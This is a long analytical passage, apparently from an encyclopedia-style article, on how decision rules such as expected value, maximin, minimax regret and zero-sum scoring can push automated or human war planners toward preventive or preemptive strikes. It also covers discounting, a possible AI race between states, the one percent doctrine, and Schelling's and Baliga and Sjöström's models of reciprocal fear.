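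### The value of being able to strike later

A government can gain by waiting for better information, whether it is in a crisis or facing a slow decline. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of being able to postpone an irreversible decision.

In the running example, peace is worth 45 on average and a first strike is worth 50. That average could come from two equally likely cases. If the rival's rise stalls, peace will be worth 80, and if it continues, peace will be worth only 10. In this version of the example, the planner will learn within a year which case it faces. A strike at that point would be worth 40, because the planner's odds will have worsened a little. We assume there is no risk that the rival will attack in the meantime.

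If the planner waits, it has an even chance of getting peace, worth 80, or striking late, worth 40. Waiting is therefore worth 60 on average, more than the 50 from striking now. The planner that compared 50 with 45 would have started a war that had an even chance of being unnecessary.

How long the planner can wait depends on how quickly a strike loses value. In this example, waiting is better as long as a late strike is worth more than 20. The choice also depends on whether the planner would notice the rival's rise in time. If it sometimes noticed only after a strike was no longer possible, it would be left with a peace worth 10. The planner would have to expect to miss two out of three rises before striking now became the better choice.

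Secret programs do the most harm by making it more likely that news about a rival will come too late, which removes much of the value of waiting for it. Inspections have the opposite effect, even if they do nothing to slow the rival down.

A limited attack, such as an air raid on a weapons plant, is a possible middle course. Bas and Coe note that it would presumably be less destructive than a full war but might have to be repeated.

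### Deadlines, short horizons and discounting

A planner's own design can also make it see a closing window where none exists, most clearly when it has a deadline. Suppose a planning staff has been told to end a threat by the last day of the month, and its scoring method treats a standoff on that day as a failure. Peace might really be worth 80, but the planner scores it at 45, less than its score for war, and strikes. The rival has not grown stronger, but the deadline has lowered the planner's score for peace without changing its score for war.

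A deadline can also remove the option value. In the example above, the news about the rival arrives within a year. If the planner can act only in the first six months, it must again compare 50 with 45. A language model told to resolve a simulated crisis within a fixed number of turns has a similar incentive. A deadline for delivering the plan is less dangerous, as long as the planner is allowed to recommend "wait and review next month".

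The effect of a heavy discount on the future is less obvious. It might seem that an impatient planner would be more eager to fight, but in the standard models the opposite is true. The declining state fights to avoid a loss that comes later, so the less it cares about later, the less reason it has to fight. In Fearon's model, which has infinitely many periods, the condition for preventive war is

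$$\delta p_2-p_1>c(1-\delta)^2$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, $c$ is the declining side's cost of war, and $\delta$ is the weight it gives each period relative to the one before. A lower $\delta$ reduces the left side and increases the right side, and both changes favor peace. The two-period model behaves in the same way. In the first case in the table, the declining side stops wanting war if it gives the second period less than about 57 percent of the weight of the first.

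These models count the losses from a war at the moment it begins, but reprisals, occupation and lost trade can add to those losses for years after a victory. Suppose a strike would bring a benefit of 30 this year and losses of 50 next year. A planner that gives next year 90 percent of the weight of this year values the strike at 30 − 45 = −15, so it waits. If it gives next year only half the weight, the strike is worth 30 − 25 = 5, so it attacks.

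A short horizon is an extreme form of discounting, since everything beyond it counts for nothing. It removes the reason for a preventive attack if the rival's rise lies beyond the horizon, and it makes an attack look better than it is if most of the losses do. The planner's designers therefore need to check which of the two the horizon excludes. A planner with a six-month horizon would underestimate the threat from a rival expected to overtake its country in ten years. It would also be too likely to start a war that led to a long occupation, because it would ignore most of the losses from the occupation.

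Extending the horizon does not solve the problem either. A planner that weighs the next fifty years equally will count fifty years of bad terms from a stronger rival, using forecasts that nobody can make well. In Powell's model, patient states are the ones that fight. A long horizon is safer if the planner also accounts for how uncertain the distant losses are and for its ability to reconsider along the way.

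### Would a lead in AI be such a shift?

Writers on AI disagree about whether one country's progress could give its rivals a reason to attack while they still can. The concern is that a state with much better AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could prevail in every field of power indefinitely. A rival that expected this might attack before it happened. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to this case and finds a significant risk, mainly from commitment problems. It calls such a war "pre-emptive", though by the usual definitions it would be preventive.

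Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider foreign governments that fear the United States would use such an advantage to threaten their survival. The fear could be enough to cause an attack, even though it is not clear that the advantage is possible. It could also arise if the American government did not own the AI. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program that mastered the board game Go. The analysts treated a private company's achievement as an extension of American state power.

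The usual commitment problem would be especially severe for an American promise of restraint. Patell and Guest point out that a penalty large enough to bind the United States today might be trivial once AI had made the country far richer and more powerful. American intentions could also change, either because new leaders took office or because overwhelming power tempted the current ones. This reason for distrust is additional to those in Fearon's model, where motives never change.

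They also report that estimates of the danger vary widely, with Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and Zachary Burdette and his co-authors at RAND at the low end. Much of the disagreement is about whether the shift would be large, likely and durable, the conditions that Bas and Coe identify.

The main reason to doubt that the leading state's advantage would be large enough to be decisive is nuclear retaliation. The state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept, which is technically very demanding. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a preventive attack might not even work. Cyberattacks might fail to stop a rival's AI program, and bombing its data centers would mean attacking a nuclear power, since the leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. The paper describes it as hard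 to imagine either country going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless activity.

Powell's formula supports this up to a point. If a preventive war was sure to destroy more than half of what was at stake, no shift in power could justify it. But a government might think a limited attack would probably not lead to nuclear war. If it saw a 10 percent chance of a nuclear war that would destroy 90 percent of what was at stake, and expected no other losses, the expected destruction would be 9 percent. A shift in power of about 10 percentage points would then be enough to justify the attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives the Cuban missile crisis as its precedent for a government willing to run such a risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

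The second condition, that the shift be likely, depends on what leaders believe. The same paper argues that policymakers have no experience of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and will probably dismiss it as science fiction. That would lower the risk of preventive war, because leaders who do not expect a shift in power have no reason to attack to prevent it. The paper also warns that the same complacency could lead governments to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI.

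A government that doubts AI could give a rival a decisive advantage has less reason to attack, but that doubt could easily fade. Patell and Guest expect national security officials to worry more about the threat if AI keeps advancing, even if nobody can say whether such an advantage is possible. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a preventive attack is most likely if a rival's AI is visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. A government that changed its mind only at that point would have little time to negotiate or check its evidence. Disbelief may therefore delay the danger and then concentrate it into a short period.

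Rivals also have reason to wait because the shift in power might not last. Patell and Guest note that rivals might expect to catch up in AI or gain some other advantage, and other analysts think espionage would soon erase any lead. A government that expects to be behind for two years has much less reason to start a war than one that expects to be behind forever.

The result about visible arming is less reassuring for AI than for conventional weapons. Kocher used it to argue that a preventive American war against China was unlikely, because China already had nuclear weapons and would need decades to build, in plain sight, a navy able to challenge the United States worldwide. Data centers are also easy to see, but the capabilities of the AI inside them are not, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. AI rivals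 would therefore be closer to the case in which Debs and Monteiro expect attacks without conclusive evidence.

An AI race could also contribute to a war that began over something else. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status already raises fears of a war between the United States and China. If either government believed that access to those chips would decide who led in AI, it would have more to lose by backing down in a crisis over the island.

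## What does planning for the worst case recommend?

In the running example, the worst result of waiting is 20 and the worst result of striking is 50, so a worst-case (maximin) planner strikes. It strikes whether the chance of an attack is 40 percent or one in a million. At the one-in-a-million risk, an expected-value planner would score waiting at almost 80.

The value of peace makes no difference either. If the rival offered concessions that raised the value of peace from 80 to 200, the worst result of waiting would still be 20. In this table, a maximin planner attacks whenever an attack by the rival is possible and striking first is even slightly better than being struck first. The rival could reassure the planner only by making its own attack impossible, or no more harmful than a war the planner starts.

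### The strike can go wrong too

Maximin's recommendation to strike depends on the table's assumption that a strike always works. Suppose a strike might fail and leave the planner with a war worth 10. The worst result of striking is now lower than the worst result of waiting, so a maximin planner waits, even if the chance of failure is one in a thousand. An expected-value planner reacts much less. If it thinks the strike has a 5 percent chance of failing, striking is worth 48 instead of 50, and the strike threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.53.

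But the rival could have a secret weapon, which would lower the value of being struck first to 5. With that possibility included, the maximin planner would go back to striking. If either option could end in the same all-out nuclear war, the rule would not favor one over the other. Its recommendation depends on which disasters the designer lets the planner consider for each option, and on how far-fetched those disasters can be.

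Military staffs have often studied what the enemy might do more thoroughly than what might go wrong with their own plans. Abbot Smith, a historian working in American intelligence, described one reason in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (1956). Military analysts listed enemy "capabilities", meaning everything the enemy was physically able to do, without considering how their own side might respond. One of Smith's examples is the statement that the Soviet Union could launch a general war, which leaves out whether doing so would be suicidal.

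Smith wanted estimates of what would happen once American forces fought back. Military authorities objected that this was the commander's job and warned intelligence analysts not to "G-2 our own policy" (G-2 is the army's name for its intelligence staff). As a result, no national intelligence estimate of the time assessed how a Soviet invasion of Western Europe would probably go. The CIA's *Notes on Intelligence Estimates* describes the commander as comparing each possible plan with each enemy capability, using full information about friendly forces. But a commander who knows the position and condition of every unit can still be wrong about whether the plan will work.

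Analysts' incentives can add to this imbalance. Stern and Wiener (2006), in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, cite Shlomo Brom, a retired Israeli general, on why Israeli analysts exaggerated the threat from Iraq. After the surprise attack of 1973, the government had punished those who failed to foresee it. An analyst would be a hero if a bleak forecast came true, and nobody would pay much attention if it proved wrong.

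Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials had an incentive to play down the worst case for their own plan. Lawrence Lindsey, an economic adviser to President Bush, evidently lost his job for saying publicly that the war would cost $100 billion to $200 billion. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, predicted in February 2003 that the war would last between six days and six months. By June 2005 he was saying that the insurgency might last up to 12 years. In 2002, the economist William Nordhaus had published a bad scenario in which a long occupation followed the war and the cost reached about $1.9 trillion over a decade. A planner could have included that scenario, but the officials making the case for war had little reason to ask for it.

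### What minimax regret assumes

In the running example, a minimax-regret planner would compare these shortfalls from the best available option:

| | Rival is about to attack | Rival has no plan to attack | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strike now** | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| **Wait** | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The result is a tie between striking and waiting. If a better weapon raised the value of striking first to 65, the largest shortfalls would be 15 for striking and 45 for waiting, so the planner would strike. If striking first were worth only 40, the largest shortfalls would be 40 for striking and 20 for waiting, so the planner would wait.

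With two actions and two possible states of the rival, this rule always gives the same answer as an expected-value planner that puts the chance of attack at 50 percent. Striking has the smaller shortfall when

$$\text{peace}-\text{striking first}<\text{striking first}-\text{being struck first}$$

This is the same as saying that striking first is worth more than the average of peace and being struck first, which is the value of waiting at even odds. So a planner that appears not to use probabilities behaves as if the rival were as likely to attack as not, which greatly overstates the danger from most rivals on most days. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) calls it "essentially arbitrary" to assume equal odds even when nothing is known about the probabilities, since ignorance is no more a reason to believe in even odds than in any others.

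The match with even odds may not hold when there are more states or actions. Suppose the planner could also disperse its forces, which would be worth 45 if the rival attacked and 75 if it did not. Dispersing never falls more than 5 short of the best option, so a minimax-regret planner would choose it. A maximin planner would still strike, giving up a likely peace worth 75 to raise its worst result from 45 to 50.

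### Guarding against a range of plausible risks

Robust optimization falls between maximin and expected value. The planner draws up a set of plausible models, scores each option under the model that is worst for it, and picks the option with the best score. A far-fetched possibility can still affect the result, but only as much as its probability in those models allows.

Suppose the planner's staff put the risk of attack between 5 and 20 percent. In the worst case, 20 percent, waiting is worth 68 and striking is worth 50, so the planner waits. If they put the risk between 5 and 60 percent instead, waiting is worth only 44 in the worst case, so the planner strikes. It attacks in the second case because it knows less about the risk, even though it has learned nothing bad about its rival.

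The planner can avoid this bias by applying the same caution to its own strike. If the strike's chance of failing could be as high as 30 percent, and failure is again worth 10, striking is worth only 38 in the worst model. The planner would then strike only if its highest estimate of the risk of attack were above 70 percent.

Robust optimization becomes maximin when the probability range runs from 0 to 100 percent, and expected value maximization when the range has zero width. How wide the range should be depends on how much the planner knows. Sunstein thinks that complete ignorance of the probabilities is rare, at least in government regulation, and that officials can usually name a range. Often they won't need to narrow it, because if the whole range is below the strike threshold, waiting has the higher expected value at every point in it. Staff who set the top of the range high to be on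 the safe side would make a first strike more likely.

### When the rival's loss counts as a gain

Even without pessimism, a planner can favor war because of how it scores its rival's losses. A traditional chess program uses a method called minimax search, which looks several moves ahead and assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. This assumption is realistic in chess because chess is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever helps one player hurts the other equally.

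Military writers have borrowed the idea. Haywood (1954), in *Military Decision and Game Theory*, compared American command doctrine with the theory of games proposed by the mathematician John von Neumann, who favored attacking the Soviet Union. The doctrine told commanders to choose the plan with the greatest promise of success given everything the enemy could do to oppose it, and Haywood called it conservative. Cantwell (2003), in *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making*, a US Army study, proposed a ten-step method for comparing plans numerically in this way. The staff scores each combination of friendly and enemy plans for its own side, and the enemy's score is the negative of that number.

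Zero-sum planning works badly for deciding whether to go to war at all. Suppose a war would do 10 units of damage to the planner's side and 20 to the rival. Both would be worse off, but a zero-sum planner scores its own result minus the rival's, so it counts the war as a gain of 10. Kent's index of nuclear stability also counted damage to the enemy as a benefit, but gave it a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for a zero-sum planner.

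Zero-sum scoring also eliminates the bargaining range, the set of peaceful splits that both sides prefer to war. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war for all of it, and the war would cost A 10 and B 20. On average, war would leave A with 50 and B with 20. If each side cares only about its own result, both prefer any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 80. But if both care only about the difference between them, A won't accept less than 65, because war gives it an expected lead of 30, and B won't concede more than 65. At exactly 65 both are indifferent between peace and war, and at any other split one of them prefers to fight. If only A scores the conflict this way, splits between 65 and 80 remain possible, but A's planner will overlook them if it assumes that B also cares only about the difference.

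The assumption is much better suited to tactical duels, such as a fighter pilot against an air-defense crew or a destroyer against the submarine it is hunting. The two sides are already fighting and have little to bargain over. Cantwell's main example, the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, is also a reasonable use of the method because Germany and Russia were already at war. But a tool built to win battles will be a bad guide to whether to start a war unless somebody changes its objective.

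Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, treats pure conflict as a special case. It would arise in a war of complete extermination, but "otherwise not even in war", because enemies usually share an interest in limiting the damage. In a preface written twenty years later, Schelling recalls that John Strachey, a former British defense minister, told him he had not understood until he read the book that a conflict could be anything but zero-sum. Strachey knew that enemies could have interests in common, but thought of those as separate from the conflict.

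Maximin is respected in large part because of zero-sum games, where preparing for the most harmful move makes sense because the opponent gains by making it. A rival that would itself lose from a war has no such reason to attack. A maximin planner that prepares for that attack anyway is treating the rival as a zero-sum opponent, even if the planner's own objective gives no credit for harming anyone.

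### Do states respond to possibility or probability?

Some theorists of international politics think that states do plan for the worst. Brooks, in *Dueling Realisms* (1997), finds this assumption in neorealism, the theory associated with Kenneth Waltz that explains states' behavior by the lack of any authority above them. In neorealism, the possibility of war determines what states do, however unlikely war is. Brooks compares this to the minimax rule for limiting one's greatest possible loss, which is the same as maximin in this setting.

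Neorealists justify the worst-case assumption partly by the consequences of being wrong, since a state that loses a war can cease to exist. They add that nobody can be certain of another government's intentions, which may change, and that a state's only real assurance against attack is its own preparation. Kirshner, in *Classical Realism in World Politics*, likewise stresses that without a higher authority nothing guarantees that the worst will not happen. Brooks accepts these as reasons for caution but points out that they don't compel a rational state to ignore probabilities. The lack of a world government makes war possible everywhere, but not equally likely. Neorealists must therefore also assume that states are very fearful, and Brooks argues that their explanation depends mostly on this assumption.

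In the alternative, which Brooks calls postclassical realism, states weigh how likely an attack is, judging from geography, technology and economic pressures as well as the military balance. A state that plans for the worst is inclined to wage preventive war to cripple a rising power because that power might someday turn aggressive, whereas one that weighs probabilities attacks only if there is a significant chance that the rising power will use force once it is stronger.

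However, Brooks also says that states in the neorealist account discount the future heavily, because they put immediate military readiness ahead of long-term economic strength. Heavy discounting should make them less willing to attack a rising power, as it does in the standard models of preventive war.

Governments don't consistently act as if they expect the worst. Brooks cites Britain in the mid-1930s, the Soviet Union in the late 1980s and Ukraine in the 1990s as states that put their economies ahead of the fullest possible protection. Neorealists can reply that such states misunderstand the world and may suffer for it. Britain's experience after 1939 and Ukraine's after 2014 lend that reply some support. But those cases support arming against a dangerous neighbor, a much less drastic step than attacking every neighbor that could become dangerous.

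### The one percent doctrine

The best-known official statement of worst-case reasoning dates from November 2001, after American intelligence had learned that Osama bin Laden met Pakistani nuclear scientists shortly before the September 11 attacks. Vice President Dick Cheney was briefed on the meeting. According to the account that the journalist Ron Suskind reads in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney said that if there was a 1 percent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty ...".

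A government can have good reason to act on a 1 percent risk. Stern and Wiener give the example of an attack that would kill 500,000 people and has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. The expected loss is 5,000 lives a year, which would justify a great deal of effort to prevent the attack. But treating the attack as certain raises the expected loss to 500,000 lives a year, which is a hundred times too high.

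The error matters when the response is itself deadly. Stern and Wiener report one estimate of about 24,000 civilian deaths in the Iraq war by June 2005 and another of 100,000 or more by October 2004. Suppose a war that killed 24,000 civilians eliminated all the risk in the example. It would take about five years to save as many people as it killed, and a war that killed 100,000 would take twenty. A planner that treated the attack as certain would think that within the first year the war had saved more people than it killed. The invasion of Iraq may not have reduced the risk at all, since American inspectors found no weapons of mass destruction there.

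The doctrine's strike threshold of 1 percent assumes that being struck first is a hundred times as bad, compared with peace, as starting an unnecessary war. In the running example, being struck first would have to be worth −2,920 instead of 20. Someone could believe that a nuclear attack on a city would be that much worse than an unnecessary war, at least if the war was small and sure to succeed. But Cheney's rule uses the same threshold however bad the war would be.

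The philosopher Jeremy Waldron, reviewing an earlier book by Sunstein in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (London Review of Books, 2008), objects that the doctrine takes too little account of the harm a response can do. He gives Iraq as the example. Few of the people who sincerely thought that Saddam Hussein might have such weapons would have put the chance as low as 1 percent, so under Cheney's rule the invasion needed no further argument. Stern and Wiener go further, arguing that even proof of the weapons would not have been enough to justify the invasion, because the government would still have had to show that war would do more good than harm.

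Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) points out that the Bush administration did not treat every 1 percent risk as a certainty. Nearly anything has a 1 percent chance of happening. The magazine concludes that the doctrine was really a justification for ignoring unwanted analysis, since officials could choose which threats to act on and disregard anyone who called them unlikely. A planning system that applied the rule consistently could not choose among threats this way, and it would recommend far more attacks than Cheney did.

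### When is it reasonable to plan for the worst?

Worst-case planning is easiest to justify when an enemy hides its intentions. A government preparing a surprise attack tries to look peaceful, so its victim's estimate of the risk may be lowest just before the attack. A worst-case planner avoids being misled in this way because it doesn't rely on estimates of how likely an attack is.

The philosopher John Rawls set out more general conditions for using maximin, and the philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied them to precautions against disaster. In Sunstein's summary, the rule makes sense if the probabilities are unknown, the chooser cares little about doing better than the outcome maximin guarantees, and the alternatives could end in something unacceptable. Gardiner gives the example of choosing between two gambles. In the first, a person either receives $100 or is shot. In the second, the person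 receives either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Anyone who knows nothing about the odds should take the second. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, which would rule out some of the attacks a maximin planner might imagine.

A first strike rarely meets these conditions. The odds may be very uncertain, but a strike guarantees war, and a planner that wants only security strongly prefers peace. A failed strike can also be disastrous. Shelters and dispersed forces fit the conditions much better, because they protect against the worst case, and a state that turns out not to need them loses only what it spent on them.

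Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, though attractive in some circumstances. Economists often object that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow it. In his later article, Sunstein rejects that objection where the probabilities are unknown, but thinks the objection can work where officials know the probabilities are small. He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much one gives up to avoid it.

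In the running example, striking raises the worst result by 30 and lowers the best by 30, so this test favors neither option. If being struck first would destroy the country, an outcome valued at −1,000, striking would raise the worst result by 1,050 and still lower the best by only 30. But an expected-value planner would also strike in that case if the risk of attack was above about 3 percent, so the two rules would disagree only about smaller risks.

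That argument for striking depends on the strike preventing the disaster. If the rival could still destroy the country in retaliation, the worst result would be about −1,000 either way, and the planner would have given up peace without improving the worst case. *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, concludes that precaution usually counts against war. It argues that a cautious government should avoid or postpone an option whose consequences are poorly understood, even if a simple analysis favors it, and gives war as the clearest example.

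## How does this differ from the security dilemma?

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. This overlaps with the case for striking first, but either can exist without the other. A government can alarm its neighbors by building ships even if it has no thought of attacking anyone, and a planner can recommend a first strike on a rival that has done nothing new.

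### Why defensive steps look threatening

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) points out that states seldom have defenses as harmless to others as bars on a householder's windows. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut them off from their trade and colonies. Between the wars, Ramsay MacDonald assured the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. That may have been true, but the danger to Japan came from what British ships could do.

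Jervis compares the security dilemma to Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, and each prefers this outcome to any other. But a hunter who suspects that another will run off after a rabbit should chase a rabbit too, because staying put would mean going hungry. Between states, both sides like mutual disarmament best and fear being disarmed while the other is armed.

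How much states fear an attack depends on how badly they would suffer from one. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait on its island until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong powers on its borders and could not wait, so its chancellor, Metternich, claimed a right to supervise the politics of smaller states.

Planners can also make the dilemma look worse than it is. In a 1903 memorandum for the British army, W. G. Nicholson considered what would happen if Britain built a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, if Russia did, and if both did. He concluded that Britain should build. Jervis says the analysis was strongly biased because Nicholson never considered the possibility that neither would build.

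According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends on whether observers can tell defensive forces from offensive ones and whether attacking is easier than defending. A state can buy defensive forces without alarming others if those forces are recognizably defensive. When defending is easier, an increase in one state's security reduces the security of others only slightly. The dilemma is worst when a state can be safe only by expanding, because even governments content with what they have must then behave like aggressors.

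An offensive advantage can mean that a dollar spent on attack outweighs a dollar spent on defense, which encourages arms races. It can also mean that a state with a given set of forces does better to attack than to wait. This second meaning, the first-strike advantage, is common to the security dilemma and the planner's reason for preempting.

Jervis's account of 1914 shows how believing in a first-strike advantage changes what states do. The continental armies believed that whichever side moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization, so they hurried to attack. The British and German navies knew that submarines, mines and coastal guns made a similar attack at sea impossible, so they prepared to defend themselves. The generals were wrong about land warfare, and Jervis thinks that if they had known how strong the defense was, they would have rushed to their own trenches, and neither side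 would have given the other a new reason to strike.

### Two planners facing each other

In the running example, the rival had a fixed probability of attacking. Suppose instead that the rival has its own planner with the same values. If both strike at once, each has an even chance of hitting first, so each expects 35, the average of 50 and 20.

| | Rival strikes | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Strike** | 35 | 50 |
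| **Wait** | 20 | 80 |

Mutual waiting is stable, since a planner that switched to striking would get 50 instead of 80. Mutual attack is also stable, since a planner that switched to waiting would get 20 instead of 35. Both sides would much rather have mutual waiting, but which outcome they get depends on what each expects the other to do.

If $q$ is the probability that the rival will strike, striking is worth $50-15q$ and waiting is worth $80-60q$. An expected-value planner therefore strikes when $q$ is above 2/3. The threshold was 0.5 in the original example because the planner's strike was certain to land first. Here the planner's strike may not land first, so it is less useful against a rival that is about to attack.

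Two worst-case planners would always fight, because the worst result of striking (35) is better than the worst result of waiting (20). Each correctly expects the other to strike, and neither learns that peace was possible.

The difficulty for expected-value planners is that $q$ depends on what the rival thinks they will do, which in turn depends on what the rival thinks they expect. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether such reasoning could trap two rational players. The version in his 1960 book opens with an armed householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but either may shoot for fear that the other is about to.

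Schelling first supposed that each side had some chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake, and that both sides knew these chances. In this model, fear of attack either leaves the risk unchanged or makes an attack certain, and the two sides' fears do not build on each other. In the running example, if each side has a 60 percent chance of attacking irrationally, the risk is below the 2/3 threshold for striking first, so neither strikes out of fear. If one side's chance is 70 percent, the other strikes in self-defense, and the first side, foreseeing this, strikes too.

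Fear builds up between two sides if it makes each somewhat more likely to attack, instead of leaving its choice unchanged until a threshold is crossed. A nervous householder behaves this way. Schelling showed that a rational government could too, because it has to rely on an imperfect warning system. The system may mistake seagulls for bombers or bombers for seagulls, and reducing one kind of error increases the other. A government that becomes more afraid of a surprise attack will act on weaker evidence. That makes it more likely to attack because of a false alarm, which gives its rival a reason to act on weaker evidence as well.

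Suppose each side's chance of attacking during a crisis is 2 percent plus half of the other side's chance. Both chances then settle at 4 percent. If each side instead adds nine tenths of the other's chance, they settle at 20 percent, and if each adds the other's full chance, they keep rising until war is certain. Schelling found that two evenly matched sides could be better off with no warning systems at all, as long as they valued winning by surprise less than peace. But a government can't easily check what evidence its rival would act on, so an agreement to require stronger evidence before attacking would be hard to enforce.

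### How a few aggressors can make everyone attack

In Schelling's first model, everyone knew how likely each side was to attack without a good reason. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) instead assumes that each side knows its own preferences but not its rival's. It finds that a tiny share of unconditional aggressors can then make everyone aggressive. That model is about acquiring weapons, but *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) applies the same reasoning to a decision to attack.

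Suppose each possible rival has its own threshold for striking. The planner in the two-player game has a threshold of 2/3, while a more fearful one might strike at a risk of 10 percent. Suppose also that 2 percent of possible rivals always attack, that the thresholds of the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that nobody can tell which kind of rival it faces.

Everyone then faces at least a 2 percent risk of attack, so those with thresholds below 2 percent strike as well. This raises the risk to about 4 percent, so those with thresholds below 4 percent also strike, and the process continues through every threshold. The only outcome consistent with everyone's reasoning is that everyone attacks, including those who would strike only if they were almost certain of being attacked.

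Let $G(q)$ be the share of possible rivals that would strike if they put the risk of attack at $q$. The chain reaches everyone if

$$G(q)>q \quad\text{for every } q \text{ below } 1$$

At any given level of risk, more rivals must be willing to strike than it takes to create that risk. Baliga and Sjöström's "multiplier condition" guarantees this as long as there are some unconditional aggressors, however few. The condition fails if moderately aggressive types are too rare.

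Here are three cases with the same share of unconditional aggressors:

| Always attack | Never attack | Thresholds of the rest | Share that attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 100% |
| 2% | 10% | Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | About 17% |
| 2% | 0% | Spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.8 | 2%, if everyone expects peace |

The second case follows a model in *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström 2011), where a group that never attacks keeps the fear from spreading to everyone. Even so, the aggressors increase the risk to about eight times their own share. In the third case, nobody else is nervous enough to react to a 2 percent risk, so the chain never starts. But mutual attack is also stable in that case, so it could still happen if both sides expected it.

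The result also requires uncertainty about both sides' preferences. In the 2004 model, the contagion can't occur if everyone knows one side's preferences. A side must also be unable to infer its rival's preferences from its own, which is a reasonable assumption if preferences depend on matters such as a leader's temperament or domestic politics.

This shows that rare aggressors can cause a general war, but not that they usually would. In the three cases, the outcome depends heavily on how the thresholds of possible rivals are distributed, which no government knows. The chain of reasoning is also long. In the first case, it takes about 34 more rounds before half of the possible rivals attack. Few officials would reason that far, but software that solved for the stable outcome would reach it directly.

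Talking can break the chain, even when nothing binds the two sides to what they say. In the 2004 paper, Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which the messages convey some information, even though every government wants its rival to hold back and so has a reason to claim to be peaceful. The most aggressive and the most peaceable governments both send a friendly message, while the fairly tough ones in between send a hostile one.

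The fairly tough governments do this because they care most about knowing what the rival will do. If both sides send a hostile message, each learns that the other is not an unconditional aggressor, and neither arms. If only one does, both arm. If both messages are friendly, the peaceable governments do not arm, and they accept a small risk that they are being fooled. This risk is acceptable to them because the fairly tough governments, which formed the middle of the chain, have identified themselves. When unconditional aggressors are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero.

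Rival states have sent each other both sincere and insincere friendly messages. Britain sincerely proposed a "naval holiday" to Germany for 1913, but Germany turned it down. In 1935, Hitler accepted a limit on the German fleet that he did not intend to respect.

### What if each side knew the other's intentions?

Only some of a planner's reasons for attacking depend on doubt about the rival. Suppose both planners in the two-player game knew that the other preferred peace and would attack only out of fear. Mutual attack would still be an equilibrium, but Baliga and Sjöström think that rational players who knew this should be able to settle on peace, perhaps after talking. *War with Crazy Types* (Acharya and Grillo, 2015) gives a stronger result for a different model of a dispute, in which peace is the only outcome if both leaders are known to be strategically rational, but not if one of them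 might be a "crazy type" who always behaves aggressively.

Fear-driven preemption would therefore largely disappear, although a government that knew its rival's intentions could still react to a false alarm about an accidental launch.

A preventive attack can happen without this kind of doubt. Because of the commitment problem, a planner that expects the value of peace to fall from 80 to 45 strikes even if it is sure the rival will wait.

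One side's preventive motive can also give the other a preemptive one. Suppose peace is still worth 80 to the rising state. If it knows that the declining state is about to attack, it can get 20 by waiting or 35 by striking, so it strikes. Here, better knowledge of the declining state's intentions makes the rising state more likely to attack.

An overwhelming first-strike advantage would also remain. If striking first were worth 85 and peace 80, each planner would prefer to strike, however harmless the other was. Both would strike, and each could expect only 52.5 (the average of 85 and 20). This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does. Baliga and Sjöström call this a deterrence problem rather than a security dilemma, and their results about talking don't apply to it. Fearon's condition for a peaceful settlement, which compares the first-strike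 advantage with the costs of war, shows when bargaining could still help.

| Reason for striking | Change to the running example | Choice if the rival is sure to wait unless provoked |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of being attacked | None | Wait |
| Worst-case planning | None | Wait, if the planner can rule out an attack |
| Expected decline | Peace falls to 45 | Strike |
| Overwhelming first-strike advantage | Striking first rises to 85 | Strike |

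The worst-case planner waits only if the information is good enough to remove the rival's attack from its list of possibilities.

Real governments could never pass this test completely, because intentions change. Jervis observes that leaders committed to the status quo can't bind their successors, or even their own later selves. This matters most for preventive attacks, which depend on the most distant forecasts. If the declining state knew that its rival would never exploit its new strength, peace would still be worth 80 and the reason to strike would disappear, but even the rival's present leaders can't know that.

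Beliefs about the future can have the same effect even on a leader who distrusts preventive war. Bismarck called it "committing suicide from fear of death". But he also said that no government would be foolish enough to let the enemy choose the time if it regarded war as inevitable.

### Do these games explain war?

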